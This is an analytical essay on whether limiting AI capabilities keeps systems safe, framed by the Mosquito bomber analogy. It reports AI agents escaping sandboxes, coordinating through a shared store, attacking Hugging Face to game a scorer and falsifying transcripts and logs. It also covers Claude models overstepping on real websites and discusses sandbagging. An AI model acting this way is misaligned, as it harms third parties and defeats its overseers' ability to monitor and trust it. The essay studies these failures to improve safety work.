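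### What OpenAI's isolation was meant to guarantee

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure everything the models could do. It also wasn't running its monitors for written reasoning on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The safety of the tests therefore depended mainly on isolation.

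Each agent worked in its own sandbox. It was not supposed to communicate with the other agents or reach the internet, where it might attack someone. But agents often need software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared store on its own network. Unlike the agents, the store could go online to download packages.

Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about this sort of arrangement too. Another of their principles is that users should share as few mechanisms as possible, since any shared mechanism may become a channel between them. OpenAI's agents turned the store into a message board, and they also found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

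Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the period from 7 to 13 July for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

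The message board made each escape much more dangerous. Suppose 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping. There is a 70 percent chance that at least one escapes (1 − 0.999^1,200), but on average only about one does. If the agents can communicate, the first to escape can tell the others how it got out.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to pass a test in which some tasks had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

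Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made answers. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags.

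Some agents reasoned that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. At least one had similar doubts but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This result is a strong argument for giving even a confined agent clear instructions. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any one that ignored its instructions could have shared a way out with the rest.

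### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around then, but the leaders of incident response did not realise its significance |
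| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July |
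| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats from large amounts of security data. At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

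Hugging Face also encountered false alarms like those that affected Fable 5's users. When it tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because the log contained many attack commands. It used an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI raised the decisive alert 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and nearly eight weeks after 26 May. Slow detection was only part of the problem, because an employee or a tool had noticed something in May, June and early July, and each time the agents were able to continue or start again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights the June alert.

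OpenAI believes its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so detecting this incident was an easier test than detecting a new kind of attack would be. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

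### Records the agents could not change

Investigators reconstructed the attack from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents had tried to falsify these transcripts to fool the scorer. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, they disguised at least one command as another, though only in small experiments. They also tried to edit past records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they changed some logs, but that the team did not see them alter the originals from which the transcripts came. The review could therefore work partly because the confinement had still protected those originals.

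### Anthropic's missing limits

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the test environments and left them connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

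Anthropic's first search for such cases missed one, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a group that also had internet access. It came across that group in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no more cases as serious as those four.

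Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In October Anthropic reported milder incidents on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting forms it should not have, bypassing restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and evading limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

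In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

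Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In August it had already turned off internet access by default for cybersecurity tests, but the October incidents happened during ordinary work such as web searches and form-filling. The suspension will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

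Anthropic added a limit because its monitoring was too slow. An agent can submit a form in seconds, and someone who reads the transcript weeks later is too late to stop it. Without a connection, the agent cannot submit the form at all. But the suspension prevents Anthropic from testing how its agents behave on the live web, where customers will use them. It could test them on copies of websites, though an agent might behave differently if it recognised a copy. Anthropic seems to regard the suspension as a temporary substitute until it has good monitoring.

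### Were the limits just badly built?

A supporter of capability limits could reply that these incidents show only that the limits were poorly implemented. That is clearly true of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the limit was only a sentence in the instructions. It is also true of the police tip, because an agent with a live connection and a page full of forms was not meaningfully confined.

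The reply is only partly right about OpenAI. Its agents all shared the same login details for the package store, which had internet access. Both choices went against advice from 1975. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the store from these environments, which it could have done earlier.

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. After the failure in early July, OpenAI closed the escape routes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found another way onto the internet. Better workmanship would have helped, but agents can escape through a single flaw that the developer misses. A sandbox that is good enough for one model may also be too weak for a more capable one.

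The reliability of a limit depends largely on whether the developer has removed a connection or only guarded it. An agent on a computer with no network cannot break into Hugging Face, however skilled it is. A guarded connection is only as secure as the software that guards it, and breaking software is one of these agents' strongest skills. Yet most useful agents need some connections. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

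Someone also has to check whether a limit still holds. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months because a sandbox with an open connection can look just like a closed one. Both companies therefore tightened confinement and added monitoring. OpenAI now blocks more network traffic and requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the agent can carry them out, then ends the task and alerts a person.

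Anthropic also asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real evaluation starts, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests the first sandbox against the skills it has to withstand. If the model fails to escape, the testers still have to decide whether it could not or just did not try hard enough.

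## Arguing that a system is safe because it cannot do the harm

A developer who wants to release a model on the grounds that it cannot do some harm faces the same problem as the sandbox testers, on a larger scale. In 2024, researchers began to set out what such a developer would have to prove.

A safety case, a format borrowed from older industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start a safety case early in development and keep revising it until they take the system out of service.

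*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may say that it is safe (deference). In the paper, "control" covers both monitoring and sandboxes. An inability argument has to hold without either, even if the developer published the weights.

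### From a harm to a test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for hacking. The developer starts with the harm, an unacceptable increase in the risk of cyberattacks, and breaks it into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The paper advises developers to test the easiest scenarios first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This shortcut is sensible, but models' skills are more uneven than people's, so a model may fail at a task that is easy for a person and succeed at one that is hard.

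A developer can't test a model by letting it attack a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need the same skills. For hacking, these are usually capture-the-flag exercises, like the ones OpenAI's agents were working on in July 2026. The developer also needs a pass mark. In the template, the model must not raise the untrained attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so someone has to measure how well beginners and apprentices do on the same exercises without the model.

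Then the evaluators try to get the best possible performance from the model. They rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it, and fine-tune it on examples of solved tasks. They stop only when further changes bring little improvement.

If the model still fails, the developer has to show that it fails by a comfortable margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing it on easier versions of the task. For example, a model that can write a working exploit once someone points out the flaw is closer to dangerous than one that can't even with that help. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the evaluators were about as inventive as the people who will try to misuse it.

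The argument works only if all six premises that Clymer and colleagues list are true. A developer who was 90 percent sure of each one, with independent doubts, would be only 53 percent sure of all six (0.9^6). To be 99 percent sure of all six, the developer would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each. If any premise is false, the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, though it may still be.

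Even this template includes some monitoring. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional cyberattacks, which evaluators can list and test, from novel ones that nobody has thought of yet. For novel attacks, the developer watches how people use the model and what new attacks appear, revises the safety case if necessary, and keeps a procedure for taking the model offline. This could take much less work than checking every request. But nobody can take an open-weight model offline, and Goemans and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

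### Why failure proves less than success

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators wrote a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon.

Some of this uncertainty is statistical. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99^300), so 300 straight failures can't rule out a success rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes. This matters most where the attacker can easily recognise a success, as with an exploit that either works or doesn't. Someone with 1,000 different recipes for a toxin, ten of them correct, would find it much harder to identify the correct ones.

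The tests also have to be hard enough. Before the June release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not find the limit. It still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the trend across earlier models, some weaknesses it had noticed, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgment may well have been correct, but it was a forecast, and the tests had not shown that the model lacked the ability.

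Harder tests help only temporarily, because new models soon become too capable for them, as happened with CyberGym. In November, METR's researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. To show a margin, evaluators need tasks the model cannot do, and tasks that are too hard for the best models take skilled people a long time to write and check.

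Fine-tuning makes the results harder to interpret in another way. Evaluators use it to bring out an ability the model already has, but enough fine-tuning can teach a new one. If a model passes a virology test only after training on thousands of virology papers, it may not have known the subject before. The difference is important if the model stays on the company's servers, because the company can refuse to let customers run that sort of training, but it hardly matters for an open-weight model, which anyone with the weights can train in the same way.

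### Underperforming on purpose

A model might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so, for example, if it recognised that a high score would lead to restrictions. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By 2026 that was harder to assume, because Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, though recognising a test is not the same as choosing to fail it.

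Evaluators usually check for a hidden skill by fine-tuning the model. They solve the tasks themselves and train the model to imitate their solutions. If the model has been hiding the skill, even a little of this training should raise its score sharply, because the training directly rewards each correct step. A model that lacks the skill should improve slowly.

Clymer and colleagues list several ways that training a model on human examples could fail to reveal a skill it has. The model might be able to do the task by a method the examples don't show, or the evaluators might have too few examples. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. They consider a failure to bring out the skill with reinforcement learning even weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, and a model that never tries properly produces none.

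Sandbagging matters less when a safety case is about criminals using the model, because a skill that the model hides from everyone is of little use to them. When the danger is the model itself, the hidden skill is the most important thing to find, and the inability argument depends on results from a system whose honesty is in doubt. To establish that the model is performing as well as it can, an evaluator has to make part of a trustworthiness argument too.

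### A trial with 153 novices

Tests on a computer don't show whether a model would help a person do something in the physical world. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the main steps of reverse genetics, a technique for making a virus from a copy of its genetic code.

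The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The control group relied on the internet, while the other could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. Participants could read online discussion forums but not post questions, so they couldn't ask experts there for help.

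Help from the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core set of tasks. This is better evidence about the risk from novices than a multiple-choice score, because participants had to do lab work, which takes hand skills and patience as well as knowledge. It also shows that a test of knowledge alone can be misleading, since the researchers had picked those models for their performance on biology benchmarks.

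But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If each group had about 76 people, and 15 succeeded in one and 23 in the other, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though the second group had about 50% more successes. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skills that novices lack and might benefit more from better advice.

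The result also applies only to the mid-2025 models in the trial, which companies soon replaced. A developer in December 2026 can't use it to argue that a new model is safe. The models were already more than six months old when the paper came out in February 2026. Four months later, Anthropic considered its new model's biological abilities serious enough to block almost all biology questions at launch. An eight-week trial, with months of preparation and analysis, is slow compared with the pace of releases. Evaluators can use a trial like this to check whether their quicker computer tests predict real laboratory work, and then rely on those tests for new models, as long as the new models resemble the ones in the trial.

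### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that its models' misalignment, a tendency to act against their developers' intentions, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument rests only partly on inability. Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills needed to do harm without detection. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment existed. Anthropic acknowledges that the covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

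Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

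Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. The reviewers could criticise the reasoning but could not run their own tests to check particular claims, so their doubts about the method are better supported than their estimate of the risk.

If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do the harm, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards or the alignment training improve enough to compensate. And if the methods for assessing risk can't detect the rise, Anthropic may not find out that it has lost its main protection.

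The margin seems to have been thin already in one area. In November, METR reviewed for a second time, with much more access, the danger that AI systems would automate AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Crossing an early warning threshold is not itself a catastrophe, because the threshold is meant to leave time to prepare, but some of that time is lost while it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

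Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or only better at the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

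Researchers had expected inability arguments to stop working eventually. Clymer and colleagues rated them strong for practicality and the evidence they could provide, but weak for how far they would extend to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same prediction about control arguments, since these also assume that the system isn't good enough to beat its restrictions. Developers would then have to argue that the system could do the harm but reliably wouldn't. METR found that part of Anthropic's case the least convincing.

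The prediction is about general-purpose systems. An inability argument for a narrow one such as AlphaFold need not expire.

### How long does a margin last?

Sometimes a model can already do the harm, but only at a price few people would pay. That safety margin is easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

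Other estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the average cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. It also cites estimates of falls between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year in the price of each token, depending on the level of performance. The table applies three of these rates to the $10,000 task:

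| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the task costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $3,096 | $959 | 3.9 years |
| 13-fold | $770 | $59 | 1.8 years |
| 24.5-fold | $408 | $17 | 1.4 years |

The last column comes from this formula:

time = log(cost today / cost the attacker can afford) / log(yearly fall)

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the margin, so a much larger margin doesn't last much longer. At 13-fold a year, making the task ten times as expensive delays the attacker by only about 11 months, and making it 100 times as expensive does so by less than two years.

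These calculations assume that dangerous tasks get cheaper at the same rate as benchmark questions, which may not be true, especially if most of the cost is laboratory equipment or skilled labour. The assumption is more reasonable for hacking, which is done almost entirely on a computer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If that cost also fell 13-fold a year, an exploit would cost about $77 a year later and $6 the year after.

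The formula doesn't help when no model can do the task at any price. The developer then has to predict when a model will first succeed, after which the price may fall quickly.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

Open-weight models make the timing more important, because users can remove their safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

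Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grew by another 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared, so the measured lag depends partly on how recent the last release was. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which suggests that it had not changed much. The lag behind the companies' unreleased models may be longer.

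In cybersecurity the lag is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found in October that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two studies used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap had widened again.

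AISI tested separate skills and whole attacks, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on the separate skills, but only about as well as one from the previous November on the long attack. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

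The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks easy enough that both models always solved them, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices, a 45-fold drop.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If the lag in cybersecurity stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking skill would arrive between early December 2026 and early January 2027. This is only a rough guide, because AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

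### When a limit wears out and when rivals lack it

A model that could not do something at release may become able to do it later, as users find better prompts, connect new tools, build better agent software or fine-tune it. Clymer and colleagues expect agent software in particular to keep adding to what models can do, so they want developers to show a large safety margin at the start. For an open-weight model, that margin has to last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

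A limit on one model can also hold while another company sells a model without it. Suppose a model is trained on data that contains no virology and still has no knowledge of the subject ten years later. Its safety case would still be correct, but within a few months of its release a would-be poisoner might be able to download another model that had been trained on virology. The margin would have disappeared even though the limited model hadn't changed, as the Mosquito's did when Germany built faster fighters.

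The 13-fold fall in cost and the open-weight lag are mostly evidence about competing models. Epoch AI's estimate tracks the cost of reaching a given score with any available model, and Raschka's compares different companies' models, so neither shows that a particular model's limits weaken over time. They also give no reason to prefer monitoring, since Anthropic's classifiers can't stop anyone from using GLM-5.3.

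Competitors that sell unrestricted models undermine a company's limits most when the danger is misuse, because a criminal needs only one such model. When the danger is that an AI system will act against people on its own, limiting a system still makes that system safer, whatever other companies sell. A hospital that replaces a general agent with a program that can only read scans has one fewer system that could get out of control, even if the hospital next door keeps its agent.

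## Where the comparison with the Mosquito holds and where it fails

A Mosquito crew's safety depended on the German fighters, but a limited AI system's safety does not always depend on an adversary. The comparison is therefore useful for some AI problems and misleading for others.

People can take on an analogy's assumptions without noticing. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review by Matthijs Maas, cites a 2011 study in which most people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing. A smaller majority did so after reading about it as a "virus", and that group gave more weight to public-health measures. The review collects 55 comparisons people have made with AI, including a brain, electricity and a nuclear weapon, but no aircraft.

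Maas warns that choosing one comparison hides the others, and that a comparison can leave out an important trait of the technology or suggest one it doesn't have. The Mosquito makes AI safety look like a race against an enemy, while Kletz's chemical plants make it look like a search for unnecessary hazards. A developer who knew only the Mosquito story might never ask whether a dangerous ability was worth having.

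### Testing the two sets of roles

In the misuse reading, the AI product is the bomber and a criminal is the fighter. The comparison holds in that the criminal can improve and the developer has to guess by how much. It fails when the criminal succeeds, because the product still works and somebody else is hurt, whereas the RAF lost an aircraft and two men when a German fighter shot down a Mosquito. The developer therefore has less reason than the RAF to notice that it has lost its margin over the attacker, unless the law makes it pay for the damage.

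In the loss-of-control reading, the AI is the fighter, and developers have an advantage the RAF never had. They design the fighter themselves, so they can make it less dangerous by training a less capable system. The Allies could limit German fighters only by bombing the factories. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961) describes how this became the main aim of Pointblank, the Allied bombing plan of 1943. The campaign went badly that year because Germany's existing fighters protected the factories that were making new ones.

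But the developer also makes money by selling more capable systems, whereas de Havilland had no reason to help Messerschmitt build a faster fighter. On the loss-of-control reading, a limit is therefore more likely to work, but the developer is also more tempted to remove it.

### Costs, weak safeguards and margins

Every safeguard requires giving something up. George Volkert counted the bombs a bomber gave up, and the extra men it needed, to carry gun turrets. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) discuss the AI equivalent, a "safety tax", which is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe. The more a safeguard requires developers to give up, the more of them will refuse to adopt it. For example, AI systems as weak as those of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because too many people want what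 newer systems can do.

A weak safeguard may also be worth dropping. The American day bombers are stronger evidence for this than the Mosquito's own record, because the Americans tried the opposite policy. Their bombers had heavy armour and many guns, and flew in tight formations so that the gunners could protect one another. According to Webster and Frankland, German fighters still inflicted such heavy losses in 1943 that the Americans had to cut back their raids, and at times almost stop them.

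Turrets also failed to protect eleven British Venturas that set out to bomb a power station in Amsterdam on 3 May 1943. NZETC's *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)* records that more than seventy German fighters attacked the bombers and their Spitfire escort. The Venturas' gunners claimed at least two fighters, but only one Ventura got home. This one raid shows how little turrets could do against a large, well-placed force, though not how useful they were on an ordinary day.

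The Americans solved their problem with long-range fighter escorts, which protected the bombers better than their guns did. Likewise, an AI company might be right to scrap a monitor that misses most attacks and constantly interrupts honest customers, but it would still have to decide what to replace it with.

The margin also depends on where people use the system. No. 105 Squadron lost 26 Mosquitos in 548 sorties with No. 2 Group (4.7 percent) and 10 in 4,947 with the Pathfinders (0.2 percent), according to Lancaster Archive's *No. 105 Squadron*. An AI model that can't break into a bank's well-maintained computers may still be able to break into a small clinic's old ones. A safety claim about a model is therefore incomplete without a description of where people will run it.

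Bad luck can also remove a margin. On 3 May the Germans had gathered extra fighters near Amsterdam because their governor of the Netherlands was visiting Haarlem, much as a party congress had brought fighters to Oslo the previous September.

### Measuring speed and inferring inability

The RAF could measure a Mosquito's speed directly by timing it over a set course. But when an AI model fails a test, the evaluator sees only the failure and has to infer that the model couldn't have succeeded. It may have failed on purpose, or a more skilled tester might have got a better result. METR, for instance, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low but doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

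The contrast slightly overstates how much the RAF knew. It could measure the Mosquito's speed, but it had to guess the speed of fighters that Germany had not yet built, and the people who guessed that the Mosquito would soon lose its lead were nearly right. An AI developer has to make a similar guess about the tools and texts that future misusers will have, and must also infer its own model's capabilities from tests.

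### The crew's interest in survival

A Mosquito's crew wanted to get home, so when speed was not enough they turned, dived or hid in cloud, adding protection that the designers had not planned. An AI agent may instead look for ways around its limits, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

Critics have raised the same objection to earlier comparisons with aviation in online debates about AI safety. They say that engineers never had to fear an aeroplane that would fly safely until everyone relied on it and then crash on purpose. Others think this objection assumes too much. They argue that AI has so far developed like an ordinary technology and that the unlimited pursuit of power some researchers predicted has not appeared.

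The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The agents worked around their limits with skill and persistence, which aeroplanes do not do, but they were mostly trying to pass a test.

The fighter in the comparison can also mislead, because its pilot intends to shoot the bomber down. A reader who pictures a hostile pilot may overlook the more common danger of an agent that causes damage while trying to finish its job. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) mentions work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways people describe AI as if it were human and advises how to avoid them.

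This difference matters much less when the concern is misuse. A chatbot's ignorance of virology hinders someone trying to use a virus as a weapon, whether or not the chatbot has goals of its own.

### A safeguard that improved the product

The Mosquito's safety tax was negative, because it was a better bomber without guns. The RAF therefore had reasons to want it even if the safety argument proved wrong.

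Most limits on AI make a system less useful, but how much less varies a great deal. Filtering out texts on biological threats did not noticeably lower small models' general test scores, and a shop loses little by giving its agent read-only access to the order database. A company that removes internet access from a general agent it sells loses much of the product. Developers will probably adopt limits that sacrifice little usefulness without much pressure. The Mosquito example doesn't show that they would accept larger sacrifices, because nobody had to persuade de Havilland to accept a worse aircraft.

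### Fighters and copies

The Mosquito stayed fairly safe even after it lost its lead in speed, because Germany had to build its jets one at a time and then find fuel, an airfield and a trained pilot for each.

An AI developer can't count on this kind of scarcity. Once one person has found a way to strip a limit from an open-weight model, that person can publish the altered model for anyone to download. Kurt Welter, the Luftwaffe's best-known hunter of Mosquitos at night, could not copy his skill to the other pilots in his unit, but an AI agent can post its method where a thousand other agents will read it.

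Copying helps defenders as well. A developer can fix the safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas the RAF had to wait for factories to deliver a better Mosquito. Developers can do this only for models that stay on their own computers.

### Losses too large to learn from

No. 2 Group's Mosquito losses were terrible for the crews, but they let the RAF estimate the loss rate fairly well. Allowing for chance, the true rate was probably between about 3.5 and 7 percent.

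A developer can't measure the rate of a catastrophe in this way. If something has never happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can usually say with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. If 100 AI systems ran for a year without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 3 percent per system per year. To show that it was below one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe. These calculations also assume that the systems are independent, and copies of one model are not.

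Many AI failures are small enough to learn from. Developers have learned a lot from jailbreaks and escaped agents, most of which did limited damage. But small failures may teach them little about rare large ones, especially if a system has to become more capable before it can cause a large one.

### Guns are not oversight

A more basic flaw in the comparison is that it equates the gunners with monitoring. Gunners watched for attackers and fired at them, but they didn't oversee the aircraft. Their closest equivalent in an AI company is a classifier that blocks dangerous requests as they arrive, which is only one part of oversight. Oversight also includes finding out how often and why a system fails, and having someone with the authority to change how people use it.

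The RAF had all of that, and kept it when it adopted an unarmed bomber. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes the research section that Bomber Command set up on 18 September 1941, two months before the first Mosquito bombers reached a squadron. One of the section's tasks was to "ascertain the cause of casualties" so that the Command could reduce them. The head of Bomber Command at the time wanted to know how to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost.

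After each sortie the squadrons filled in forms, which gave early figures for how many bombers the enemy had intercepted. The section's analysts then checked these figures against the combat reports that crews had to write after every interception, and used the results to judge how well the German defences were working. They kept reporting on losses and interceptions until the end of the war. By 1944 the section normally had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants, and one of its groups dealt only with losses.

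The RAF had also learned not to rely on the crews' accounts. In the summer of 1941 the Prime Minister's statisticians examined photographs from night raids and concluded that only about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Someone who reviews an AI agent's work has the same reason to check the files it changed and not just its summary.

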